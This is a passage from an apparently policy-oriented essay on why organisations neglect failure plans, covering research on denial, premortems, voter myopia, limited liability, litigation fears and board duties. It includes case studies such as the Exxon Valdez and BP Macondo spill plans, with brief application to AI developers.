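Bénabou also considers a manager and a worker. A worker can lose their job if the manager ignores bad news, whereas a manager loses little if a worker is too enthusiastic. The manager's attitude therefore strongly affects the worker's but is hardly affected by it. When this imbalance is large enough, workers share their manager's attitude, whether that is realism or complete denial. A failure plan that junior staff write on their own initiative is unlikely to change much if the leadership doesn't want to hear about failure.

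Even so, the members of a group may want protection for dissenters. When carrying on would be harmful, denial makes them worse off on average, so before any news arrives they would agree to rules that require bad news to be disclosed. Once bad news arrives, people who care enough about hope would all prefer not to listen. Bénabou calls this the curse of Cassandra, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. This is a reason to appoint critics and protect whistle-blowers early, while everyone still expects things to go well.

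Bénabou acknowledges that nobody had formally studied this kind of wishful thinking across a whole firm or market, so he relies on cases. The best of them comes from the American housing crash. Ing-Haw Cheng and colleagues looked at how mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities bought and sold their own homes. These managers were more likely to buy at the peak, and slower to sell as prices fell, than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. They would not have done this if they had known the market was about to crash and were merely fooling their customers.

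Other researchers found that bank analysts had understood quite well what a fall in house prices would do to their securities, but had thought such a fall very unlikely, even after prices began to drop across the country. A written failure scenario is of little use if its readers have decided that the failure won't happen.

### Whether a backup plan weakens effort

Leaders sometimes have a better reason for keeping failure off the agenda. People with something to fall back on may not try as hard. Shin and Milkman (2016), in *How backup plans can harm goal pursuit*, tested this in four experiments. Participants unscrambled sentences to win a small prize. Before they began, some had to think of what they could do if they didn't win. Those competing for a free snack, for instance, thought of other ways to find free food on campus.

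| Participants | Prize | Sentences solved, with backup plan | Sentences solved, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 at a university | Free snack | 4.21 | 4.48 |
| 119 online | Skipping a five-minute task | 6.67 | 7.23 |
| 368 online | Skipping a five-minute task | 6.80 | 7.14 |
| 134 at a university | One dollar | 2.38 | 3.32 |

People with a backup plan did worse in every experiment, by 5 to 8 per cent in three of them and by 28 per cent in the one with the dollar. The online experiments also included a group that read about easy ways to save five minutes and a group that brainstormed about what to do with five spare minutes. Neither did noticeably worse than people who went straight to the task, so tiredness and a less attractive prize are unlikely explanations. In the last experiment, people with a backup plan also said they wanted the dollar less, which accounted for part of the difference.

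The effect seems real but modest. Several results only just met the usual threshold for statistical significance, and findings from people working for a snack may not apply to people pursuing a career. *First Evidence for the Backup Plan Paradox* describes separate experiments with similar results, but presents them as preliminary.

Shin and Milkman limit their claim to goals that depend on effort. A backup plan can't make anyone less lucky or less skilled, and they suggest that it may improve decisions when success is mostly outside a person's control. Whether an AI developer's alignment method works depends partly on its researchers' effort and partly on facts about the models that effort can't change. Having a plan in case the method fails would be worth a small loss of effort.

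An organisation might be able to avoid even that drawback. Scientific American's *Having a "Plan B" Can Hurt Your Chances of Success* advises managers to give the backup plan to a different person or team, and perhaps to keep it secret from those pursuing the goal. The experiments did not test this, but other research in this section gives it some support. Buehler's observers were not optimistic about other people's deadlines, and in Bénabou's model people whose fortunes depend less on the project have less reason to deny that it is failing. Secrecy is more doubtful, because the people who would have to carry out the plan couldn't rehearse it, and if it leaked they would learn that their managers had been preparing for their failure.

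### The premortem

The best-known remedy for a team's optimism is the premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in a 2007 article. Collins sets out the procedure in *The premortem*. The leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Each member, working alone, writes down every possible reason for the failure, including those they would normally keep quiet about out of politeness or office politics. Starting with the project manager, the members take turns reading out one reason each until they have listed them all. Afterwards the manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

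Announcing at the start of a premortem that the project has failed makes dissent part of the task. In one of Klein's examples, a team was developing software for military planners of air campaigns. During the premortem, a member who had said nothing until then pointed out that the program would run too slowly on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it.

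Klein supported the method with a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He wrote that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", and many others have repeated the figure. According to Collins, the study does not show this. It found that people gave about 30 per cent more reasons when they imagined that an event had definitely happened than when they imagined that it might, but it did not assess whether those reasons were correct.

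Looking back from an imagined future may also improve the quality of plans. In *Creativity in Strategic Planning*, Rollier and Turner (1992) gave 64 professional planners two business exercises, one set in the future and the other told as if it had already happened. The planners wrote more when looking back, and their plans received higher ratings. Rollier and Turner also describe an earlier exercise at a film-lending library, where managers read invented accounts from five years ahead as though they were real. One manager said he would have supported an activity "looking forward", but didn't like the result when he looked back. These scenarios weren't specifically about failure, so they are better evidence for looking back than for the premortem itself.

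Later researchers tested the premortem. Collins describes an experiment by Beth Veinott and colleagues (2010), in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons did. In another experiment, by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), teams drawn from 101 experienced managers and engineers spent 45 minutes on a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. An expert panel judged that the teams using a premortem found more risks that were both original and plausible than the teams that brainstormed. The premortem teams were also better at spotting the rare, serious problems that people had missed in the real project the exercise was based on.

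The premortem has also done fairly well in the field. *Improving Planning*, a 2017 thesis, studied 52 army cadets working in teams on short outdoor exercises. They made fewer fouls with a premortem than with the standard military method, and the premortem took no longer. EFCOG, an association of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site and was enthusiastic. That review deserves less weight, because the practitioners were assessing their own method and had no comparison group.

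It is less clear that people act on what they find. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) studied ten teams at the start of a year-long project. The teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons they might fail. One of the main reasons was that their games were too complicated, but few teams simplified them.

Gandhi (2021) ran three studies and a pilot with a total of 2,345 people, who were predicting sports results or pursuing personal goals. Imagining failure in a premortem made them less confident than imagining success did, but also more inclined to attribute the result to outside causes. It did not affect whether they took steps to improve their results. Participants worked alone online, with no manager to collect their reasons and revise a plan, so a team might do better.

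Even a successful premortem usually produces ways to prevent failure rather than a plan for it, because the last step is to strengthen the original plan. But by then the team has already said aloud that the project failed, which is the hardest part of starting a failure plan. The leader could spend another half hour asking the group what happens the morning after the failure, including who decides to stop, how much money is left, and what the staff do instead.

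## Why money, votes and liability discourage preparation

A team that knows what it would do after a failure still needs someone to pay for the preparations. The people who control the money usually answer to voters, shareholders or courts, and any of these can give even a leader who takes the danger seriously a reason not to prepare.

### Voters and disaster spending

Some of the best evidence on voters comes from natural disasters, because governments spend money both before and after them. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending in American counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief spending included payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness spending included flood-control works and hurricane planning. They totaled each kind of spending over the three years before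 each election and estimated how it was related to the vote for the president's party, controlling for storm damage, the party's previous result in the county, lasting differences between counties and the national swing.

Spending on disaster relief won votes for the incumbent party, but spending on preparedness had no detectable effect. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in the party's vote share there, at a cost of roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Relief won votes only when the government paid it directly to individuals, not when the money went to shared needs such as clearing debris. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

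Healy and Malhotra also estimated what voters were giving up. Increasing preparedness spending by 1 per cent over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million, and damage in the next cycle was 0.105 per cent lower. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million, or $7.37 per dollar spent. Because flood defences last longer than one cycle, they also counted later benefits, discounted for interest and wear, which raised the estimate to about $15 per dollar.

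That figure is rough, because the statistical uncertainty in the damage estimate alone means it could be anywhere from about $3 to $27. It is also an average over the projects the government chose to fund, and the next project on the list would probably return less. But even $3 would be a good return, and Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) cites a US Chamber of Commerce estimate of $13.

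Later research suggests that voters do care about preparedness. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, in which 69 per cent said the government should put disaster prevention first and 20 per cent said relief. Respondents also rated an imaginary governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention improved the governor's rating 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. Real votes also suggest support for preparedness, though there are few of them. Americans approved 82 per cent of the eleven state referendums on disaster preparedness that the researchers found, compared with 75 per cent of similar referendums on all subjects.

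These findings don't necessarily contradict the election results. Survey respondents were told what the governor had done, whereas most voters don't know how much their government spends on flood control but do notice a relief cheque. Research summarised in the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* also found that state legislators underestimate their voters' interest in preparedness, so they have little reason to advertise the preparedness work they do.

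Voters may also doubt that preparation works. In *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, Hartmann (2023) asked people in flood-prone southern Malawi to choose between imaginary candidates for parliament. They preferred candidates who had worked on relief to those who had worked on preparedness. But when they learned that the preparations had reduced the damage, they valued preparedness about as much as effective relief. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, found something similar in the United States. Living through a disaster did not make people more willing to pay for preparedness, but information about its costs and benefits did affect their support.

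A politician can't count on having that information when it matters. Nobody sees the flood that a levee prevents, and if no storm comes, the levee looks like a waste. *To Act or not to Act?* (2020) models an incumbent who loses office if disaster strikes. In the model, voters may also punish the incumbent for precautions they later judge unnecessary.

Publicity might lead voters to reward preparation. In the late 1990s the federal emergency agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for preparedness projects involving local businesses and residents. The change in the president's party's vote share from 1996 to 2000 was 1.9 percentage points more favourable in these communities' counties than elsewhere, although Healy and Malhotra warn that other differences between the counties could explain this. The next administration cancelled the programme on the day of the 2001 Nisqually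 earthquake in Washington State, where people credited the programme with limiting the damage.

All this research is about storms and floods, for which nobody blames the government in advance. If a minister spent money preparing for their own policy to fail, voters would be just as unlikely to notice, and the minister would also have to explain why the policy might fail.

### Disasters bigger than the company

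Companies have a reason to underprepare for disasters they might cause, because they can lose no more than they own and their shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay the full damages judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this affects the incentive to be careful. Somebody with $30,000 treats a possible $100,000 judgment like a possible $30,000 one, because either would take everything. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage.

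Suppose a plan costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a $1,000 billion disaster from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The value of the plan to the company is:

gain = fall in probability × the damage or the company's worth, whichever is smaller

Society as a whole bears the full damage, so it gains 0.005 × $1,000 billion = $5 billion from the plan, five times the cost. A company worth $100 billion gains only 0.005 × $100 billion = $0.5 billion, half the cost, so it will not pay for the plan if it considers only its own money. It would have to be worth $200 billion to break even.

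The plan in that example is prevention, because it makes the disaster less likely. Failure plans mostly limit the damage after something has gone wrong, and a company can have no incentive to pay for that. Suppose the same $1 billion would halve the damage to $500 billion and leave the odds at 1 per cent. Society would again gain $5 billion on average, but the company would gain nothing, because the disaster would bankrupt it either way.

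These figures assume strict liability, under which a company pays for any disaster it causes. Under a negligence rule it pays only if it was careless, and Shavell found that this reduces the problem. If courts regard the first plan as part of reasonable care, a company that has it owes nothing after a disaster. A company without it has a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 billion. That expected loss of $1 billion equals the cost of the plan, so any richer company would buy it. However, courts are less likely to expect a plan that hardly anyone writes than a safety device that every competitor has installed.

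Real managers also fear prison, disgrace and, in a large enough disaster, their own deaths, so they are probably more careful than this arithmetic implies. Still, companies seem to respond to limits on what they can lose. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied oil and gas drillers in Texas, which in 2001 began requiring them to insure against damage beyond their own assets. Small drillers then broke water-protection rules noticeably less often, and those with the worst records left the business, while large drillers barely changed (American Economic Association, *Risky business*, 2019). *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) found that after the US Supreme Court gave parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs, toxic emissions by the affected subsidiaries rose by 5 to 9 per cent, apparently because they invested less in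 pollution control.

In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) argues that compulsory insurance tends to improve safety if insurers can see how careful their customers are, but can reduce it if they cannot. A company that could never pay the full damages also has little reason to buy full cover voluntarily. In the $30,000 example, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that victims would otherwise bear.

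Adequate insurance for AI may not exist. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. One person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower, but everyone agreed that it fell far short of the claims the company might face. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it warned that a catastrophe could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Bank regulators acted more directly by requiring large banks to write failure plans, whether or not the banks had a financial reason to.

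### Written scenarios in court

Even a company that would benefit from a failure plan may hesitate to write one down. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant documents unless a legal privilege protects them. The rule against hearsay doesn't stop an opponent from using a company's own memo as evidence against it. The memo can help prove that the company knew of a danger, and a company that knew and did nothing may have to pay punitive damages on top of compensation.

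A company's written estimate of a risk can later be used against it in court. In 1973 Edward Ivey, an engineer at General Motors, wrote a memo estimating the cost of deaths from fuel fires in the company's cars. He multiplied 500 deaths a year by $200,000 each, divided by 41 million cars, and got about $2.40 per car. In 1999 lawyers for six people who had been burned in a Chevrolet Malibu used the memo against General Motors at a trial in Los Angeles. The jury awarded them about $107 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to about $1.1 billion.

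Jurors may punish a company for analyzing a danger as well as for the danger itself. In an experiment published in 2000, the economist Kip Viscusi gave mock jurors cases in which a carmaker had or had not weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save. The companies that had done the analysis tended to fare worse. Placing a higher value on each life did not protect them, even though it should lead a company to install more safety equipment. The jurors read written cases, without lawyers or deliberation, but a company lawyer who read the study would have good reason to discourage such analyses.

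Evidence from General Motors suggests that companies do change what they write. A 2008 training presentation listed 69 words and phrases that employees should avoid in reports, including "defect", "deathtrap" and "rolling sarcophagus". It became public in 2014, when regulators fined the company for its slow response to ignition switches that could shut off a moving car and disable its airbags. Anton Valukas, the lawyer the company hired to investigate, found that some employees had taken no notes at important safety meetings because they thought the company's lawyers didn't want any, though he couldn't identify a lawyer who had told them so.

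Google trained its staff to avoid terms such as "market share" that might help an antitrust case against it, and in 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, criticised how far it had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail. The case wasn't about safety, but the same habit would discourage a company from writing a failure plan, since an email about what to do if its product is dangerous could hurt it much more in court than one that mentions market share.

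Nobody seems to have measured how many failure plans this fear has prevented. A company that avoids certain words could also still write a good plan in bland language. But legislators have found the fear plausible enough to act on. A 2005 federal law lets American hospitals report and analyse medical errors through approved safety organisations without the reports becoming evidence in most lawsuits.

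Companies often try to get similar protection by having their lawyers commission the analysis. This only partly works, because attorney-client privilege covers requests for legal advice but does not hide the underlying facts. A failure plan is especially hard to protect, since the people who would carry it out need to read and practise it. Writing nothing down is not much of a defence either, because a careless company is liable for dangers it should have known about.

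Securities law, by contrast, encourages companies to disclose risks. A company that sells shares to the public can be sued if its registration documents omit an important risk, so its lawyers have a strong reason to list them all. Anthropic warns investors in its filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. Even so, the warning serves its legal purpose, and it can do that without explaining what the company would do.

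### What directors have to ask

American company law does give directors one reason to look for bad news. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where a 1996 case about the healthcare company Caremark established that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings problems to their attention. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf if directors set up no such system, or set one up and then consciously ignored it. These claims were very hard to win, as the judge in the Caremark case acknowledged, and for two decades most failed before trial.

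*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty more demanding. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company recalled all its products, laid off more than a third of its staff and needed a rescue investment. According to the shareholders' complaint, managers had received several reports of contamination before the outbreak, but the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The company answered that it had complied with food regulations and that managers discussed operations with the board. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors had to try to monitor it themselves.

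The 2021 Boeing decision applied this reasoning to the two crashes of the 737 MAX, which killed 346 people. The complaint alleged that Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss the subject. The Delaware Court of Chancery let the claims against the directors proceed. It also accepted that the first crash could count as a warning the board had ignored, because the directors had allegedly treated it largely as a public-relations problem. The case settled for $237.5 million.

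In both cases the shareholders relied heavily on board minutes with little or no mention of safety. Directors who avoid a subject to keep it out of the records can therefore create evidence against themselves. A developer that tells investors its product could threaten humanity would struggle to argue that safety isn't mission critical.

The duty has limits, though. Both rulings came before trial, so neither decided whether the directors had broken it. Boeing's insurers, not its directors, paid the settlement. The duty also mainly concerns breaches of the law and threats to safety. In 2009 the same Delaware court dismissed most of a similar suit against Citigroup directors who had allegedly missed signs of disaster in the bank's mortgage business. It held that courts should not second-guess directors' judgments about business risk. The duty therefore gives an AI developer's board a legal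 reason to hear about dangerous models, but much less reason to ask what happens if a competitor wins.

### Who replaces the chief executive

Every company will eventually lose its chief executive. Planning for this costs little money, and shareholders are unlikely to object. Yet in a 2010 survey of 140 directors and chief executives by the recruitment firm Heidrick & Struggles and Stanford University, more than half of the companies could not immediately name a successor, and 39 per cent had nobody inside the company ready to take over. Boards spent an average of about two hours a year on succession planning. The survey is old, and a recruitment firm has a commercial interest in boards worrying about this, but two hours a year still seems too little.

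When a board has no plan for replacing its chief executive, directors and their advisers usually blame awkwardness. A director who raises the subject may appear to want the chief executive gone, and the chief executive often has a large say in what the board discusses. Naming a successor can also drive away the other candidates. When General Electric chose Jeffrey Immelt as its next chief executive in 2000, the two executives he had beaten, Robert Nardelli and James McNerney, soon left to run Home Depot and 3M.

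In a 2014 study of chief executives at the world's 2,500 largest public companies, the consulting firm Strategy& estimated that companies that had to force out their chief executive gave up an average of $1.8 billion in shareholder value compared with those that had planned the change. Some of that gap must have other causes, because boards dismiss chief executives when the company is already in trouble, and a better succession plan wouldn't have fixed the trouble.

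Succession planning helped McDonald's when it suddenly lost its chief executive. Jim Cantalupo died of an apparent heart attack in April 2004, and the board appointed Charlie Bell within hours. Bell learned soon afterwards that he had cancer and resigned that November. The board again had an experienced insider, Jim Skinner, ready to take over.

A chief executive's death is easier to plan for than a dismissal, because planning for a death doesn't require anyone to predict that the chief executive's strategy will fail. If the strategy does fail, the board also needs to know what the company will do instead, and naming a successor only partly settles that.

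## Plans that exist on paper but could not work

Some organisations have to plan for disaster because a regulator won't let them operate otherwise. They can meet this requirement with a plan that could never work. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke called such plans "fantasy documents". They contain promises that nobody knows how to keep, so they are little use in an emergency, but until then they reassure people that a dangerous activity is under control.

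Clarke thought of the term while studying the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill. In the public library at Valdez, the Alaskan port where the oil pipeline ends, he found that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill, as he recalls in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*. One of the book's odder examples is the US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war. According to Guillén's (2001) review of the book, postal officials had worked out who would replace dead managers and what transport would be available. Members of Congress asked who would be left to write or read letters.

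### How sincere people write them

A fantasy document often starts from something that works. Booms (floating barriers) and skimmers (machines that lift oil off the water) can recover much of a small spill in sheltered water. According to Clarke, the oil industry's planners applied assumptions from such spills to huge ones with little change. In one calculation for 4,000 barrels, they expected all but 100 to evaporate, disperse or be recovered. Clarke counted recovering 20 per cent of the oil as success, and he knew of no spill on open water where anyone had done it.

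Electricity companies similarly based their plans for nuclear accidents on their plans for storms. By comparing a rare disaster to a familiar one, managers turn something they don't understand into a risk they can calculate and accept. Guillén considers this idea the book's main contribution.

Organisations can produce such plans without anyone lying. In their study of the Shoreham nuclear power station on Long Island, Clarke and Perrow argued that organisations use these plans to justify risky systems to themselves as well as to others. Outside groups, including regulators, courts, consultants and protesters, also help to produce them. They all press for a plan, and few would accept an admission that no plan would work.

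Some people know that these plans could not work. Clarke told the online magazine Grist that his talk on fantasy documents was poorly received at a conference of regulators and oil-industry staff. Afterwards, a man came up to him outside and quietly agreed with him, but added that "we kind of have to pretend" that a response is possible.

### Prince William Sound, 1989

The Alyeska Pipeline Service Company, owned by seven oil companies, ran the pipeline and the tanker terminal at Valdez. Alaska required it to have a plan for spills in Prince William Sound, which the tankers crossed on their way to the ocean. The version the state approved in June 1987 included a scenario for a spill of 200,000 barrels (8.4 million gallons). Alyeska expected a spill that large about once in 241 years. According to Skinner and Reilly's (1989) report to the president, *The Exxon Valdez Oil Spill*, Alyeska estimated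 that it would recover about half of this oil at sea and aimed to begin its response within five hours.

Such a spill happened 21 months later, when the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef shortly after midnight on 24 March 1989 and lost 10.8 million gallons of oil, or about 257,000 barrels. The Alaska Oil Spill Commission (1990) found that Alyeska's response barge was unloaded and had storm damage. Much of the equipment lay under several feet of snow, and only one crew member could operate the forklift and the crane, so he had to go back and forth between them. The barge reached the tanker 14 hours and 24 minutes after Alyeska heard about the accident. By sunset the skimmers had collected 210 barrels, less than 0.1 per cent of the oil, and the crews stopped because they had nowhere to put any more.

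Alyeska also asked for permission to spray 50,000 gallons of dispersant, a chemical that breaks oil into droplets. It had less than 4,000 gallons at the terminal and no aircraft to spray it from. Treating the whole slick would have taken about 540,000 gallons.

The sea stayed calm for almost three days, so the crews had close to ideal conditions. By the time a storm arrived on the third night, they had recovered, dispersed or burned about 1.5 per cent of the oil.

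Alyeska's former president, George Nelson, defended the plan as a good one for the most likely size of spill, one or two thousand barrels. Alaska's rules did emphasise spills of that size, but Alyeska had also used its large-spill scenarios to win approval. The state official who approved an earlier version in 1983 wrote that the company's scenario "demonstrates on paper" that it could clean up a major spill.

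Guillén complains that Clarke never decides whether fantasy documents do harm or are merely useless. In Alaska they probably did harm. The mayor of Homer, a town whose coast was at risk, told the commission that when fishermen objected to the terminal in the 1970s, the industry showed them the plan and told them they were protected. The mayor also said that an Alyeska engineer had admitted, under pressure, that the company had always known it couldn't protect the beaches.

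The unworkable spill plan may have weakened the demand for better prevention. The interior secretary had told people worried about Prince William Sound that tankers there would have double bottoms, but the Exxon Valdez had a single hull. A Coast Guard study later estimated that a double hull could have reduced the spill by up to 60 per cent. An honest plan might not have led to safer ships, but it would have given the fishermen a stronger argument for them. Good luck also made people complacent. *A Report to the President* notes that more than 8,700 oil shipments had crossed the sound without a serious incident.

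### The Gulf of Mexico, 2010

BP's *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009) for the Gulf of Mexico was less than a year old when the company's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig on 20 April 2010. The plan's worst case for an exploration well was a leak of 250,000 barrels a day, almost as much as the Exxon Valdez spilled in total. That was more than four times the actual leak, which was 53,000 to 62,000 barrels a day according to BOEM's *Oil Spill Discussion in Appendix A*.

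The unrealistic part of BP's plan was the response. BP wrote that it could deploy skimmers with a combined recovery rate of 491,721 barrels a day (quoted in Legal Planet's *Another Information Gap in the Gulf*, 2010). The planners had already reduced, or "derated", this figure from the equipment's theoretical maximum. The well released about 4.9 million barrels over 87 days, which skimmers working at that rate could have collected in ten days. Government scientists estimated in August 2010 that skimming had removed about 3 per cent of the oil, or roughly 147,000 barrels, which would have taken seven hours at the planned rate.

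Having enough skimmers was only part of the problem, because they also had to find oil thick enough to be worth lifting. A recovery rate measures only how much liquid they can lift. Six weeks into the spill, the slick covered about 3,300 square miles, and some of the oil had sunk or was drifting below the surface, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *BP's gulf oil spill response plan lists the walrus*. Caplis notes in *How Much is Enough* that responders brought in a huge amount of equipment from across the United States and abroad, and that oil still fouled wildlife and beaches across the Gulf.

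BP's 582-page response plan also didn't discuss how to stop a deepwater blowout, according to HuffPost's *BP's Response Plan Was A Joke, Group Charges*.

Other mistakes suggest that nobody had read the plan closely. The Associated Press' *BP Spill Response Plans Severely Flawed* reported that BP's wildlife experts included a professor who had died in 2005, and that several phone numbers were wrong. BP also listed walruses, sea otters and seals among the Gulf's sensitive animals, though none of them live near there. *Remember the Gulf Walrus!*, from the advocacy group Center for Progressive Reform, explains that BP had copied from an earlier plan for the Arctic.

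BP's rivals also listed walruses in their Gulf spill plans. The House Subcommittee on Energy and Environment (2010) told ExxonMobil that the oil companies' plans were practically identical and even included the dead scientist. The executives agreed at a hearing that this was embarrassing. Hebert (2010) reported in *Congress grills oil execs on spill prep* that they also told Congress they would not have drilled the well as BP did. That may be true, but it is about preventing spills. On responding to them, ExxonMobil's own witness had conceded that when such things happen, "we are not well-equipped to deal with them".

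### Lessons that nobody learns

Post-disaster reports that should help prevent more fantasy documents can be fantasy documents themselves. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argues that officials often produce them to prove that somebody has "done something". People generally ignore the reports after publication because it is hard to test whether anyone has learned from a rare event.

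In *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?*, Birkland describes several ways governments fail to learn from disasters. Sometimes a government changes its policy before anybody has investigated, as Congress did with the Patriot Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001. An investigation can also be too shallow, and Birkland gives the White House report on Hurricane Katrina as an example. Other investigations are thorough but lead to no changes, or to changes that have little to do with the findings. Governments can learn, though. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators traced the accident to foam that had damaged a wing, and NASA began inspecting heat shields much more closely.

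The two oil spills fit this account fairly well. In 1989 Skinner and Reilly called for planning based on realistic worst cases, with enough equipment and people to handle them. Twenty years later, BP's plan included a worst case, but its planned response was no more realistic than Alyeska's. Alaska passed a law in 1990 that set a new standard for spill response. The state took the lesson more seriously than regulators in the Gulf did, perhaps because its own coast had been covered in oil.

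### Whether planning helps when the plan is wrong

Many disaster researchers would say that Clarke pays too much attention to the document. Russell Dynes and Enrico Quarantelli, sociologists who helped found the Disaster Research Center, argued that planning is mainly valuable as a process. People who plan together learn who does what and whom they can trust, and they can use this knowledge even when the disaster looks nothing like the plan. In *Creativity in Emergency Response to the World Trade Center Disaster*, Kendra and Wachtendorf similarly call advance planning the backbone of a response and say that creativity lets people adapt. For instance, New York's emergency operations centre was in one of the buildings that collapsed on 11 September, and its staff set up a replacement on a Hudson River pier within days.

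Clarke doesn't think all planning is useless either. He told Grist that airlines and the chemical industry generally plan well. So the disagreement is mostly about whether writing a bad plan still builds useful relationships, and the spills suggest that it often doesn't.

In Alaska, planning was mostly twelve years of argument between Alyeska and the state. Alyeska demanded notice before inspections and had its staff accompany the inspectors, and in 1988 it told the state's main inspector that he needed permission to take photographs. Hardly anyone involved the fishermen in the planning, though they knew the water best. They had 75 boats ready by noon on the first day of the spill, but there was no agreed plan for using them until the fourth night. The fishermen then helped protect three salmon hatcheries with booms, one of the response's few successes. This supports Dynes and Quarantelli's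 view that relationships matter, although the official planning had not created the relationship with the fishermen.

The Gulf plan had even less of a planning process behind it. Every page carries the copyright line of a Houston contractor, The Response Group, so anyone who learned something from writing it may not have worked for BP. One of the wildlife experts listed in the plan was dead, which suggests that nobody had used it to get to know them. Some of the preparation was real. BP had contracts with specialist clean-up companies, and more than 6,000 vessels and nearly 48,000 people eventually joined the response, but this could not make up for a clean-up method that didn't work at that scale.

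### Telling a workable plan from a symbolic one

An outsider without expertise in the subject can check for several signs that a plan could not work. These signs are narrower than the six parts of a usable plan described earlier, because a fantasy document can have all six on paper.

Planners should check whether a method has ever succeeded at the scale their plan describes. According to Clarke, collecting oil on the open sea never had. But the Exxon Valdez response also included a familiar job, pumping oil from the damaged ship into other vessels. About 42 million gallons remained on board, and crews removed all but 700,000 in less than two weeks. That kept far more oil out of the water than the skimmers ever removed. If a type of failure has no record to examine, planners should at least say which of their figures come from experience and which are guesses.

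Equipment should be in place and working. In December 1977 a state official checked Alyeska's equipment list for the terminal against what was there and found 137 of the 170 items broken or missing. Jim Woodle, who later ran the terminal's marine operations, told the commission that Alyeska had five booms to show inspectors but kept only two available for drills. The other three had never been used. An inspector has to see the equipment running, because a count can be misleading.

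The plan should also name one person who decides, and everyone else with a claim to the job should have agreed to this beforehand. Alyeska's plan kept Alyeska in charge of any spill unless a government agency took over, but Exxon had told the state in 1982 that it expected to manage any major spill from its own ships. Nobody resolved the contradiction, and Exxon took over on the second day. By the fourth day, Exxon, the Coast Guard and the state were running the response jointly. One official involved estimated that managers spent more than half their energy in the first couple of weeks working out who did what.

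Finally, it should be possible to fail the rehearsal. Before a drill in June 1986, Alyeska's staff spent at least a week getting the equipment to work. In November they had to pass an unannounced drill to keep the state's approval, but the terminal's superintendent had already written that he did not intend to interrupt tanker traffic for it. The drill used floating oranges in place of oil, and a state official judged the result acceptable, though "not by a wide margin". A worse result might not have mattered much. The head of the state's environmental agency at the time said that the only real penalty he could impose was to shut the pipeline, which carried a quarter of the country's domestic oil, and that he had never considered it.

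A workable plan may look less impressive than a symbolic one, because its writers have to admit what they can't do. In 1976 John Vania, a state wildlife official, reviewed the first draft of Alyeska's spill plan and called the section on rescuing oiled animals "mostly garbage". He thought cleaning birds and mammals in that climate would waste money that Alyeska should spend on preventing spills and cleaning them up immediately. The commission admired his candour and noted that Alyeska's later plans lacked it.

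## How regulators make companies plan for their own failure

Alaska could punish a bad spill plan only by closing the pipeline, which was too drastic to be a believable threat. American bank regulators have milder penalties. Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, makes the largest banks write a resolution plan, or living will, for their own failure. The banks submit their plans for review to the Federal Reserve, which is the central bank, and to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks. Every large bank has to file, so having a plan doesn't make any of them look weak.

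### What a bank has to submit

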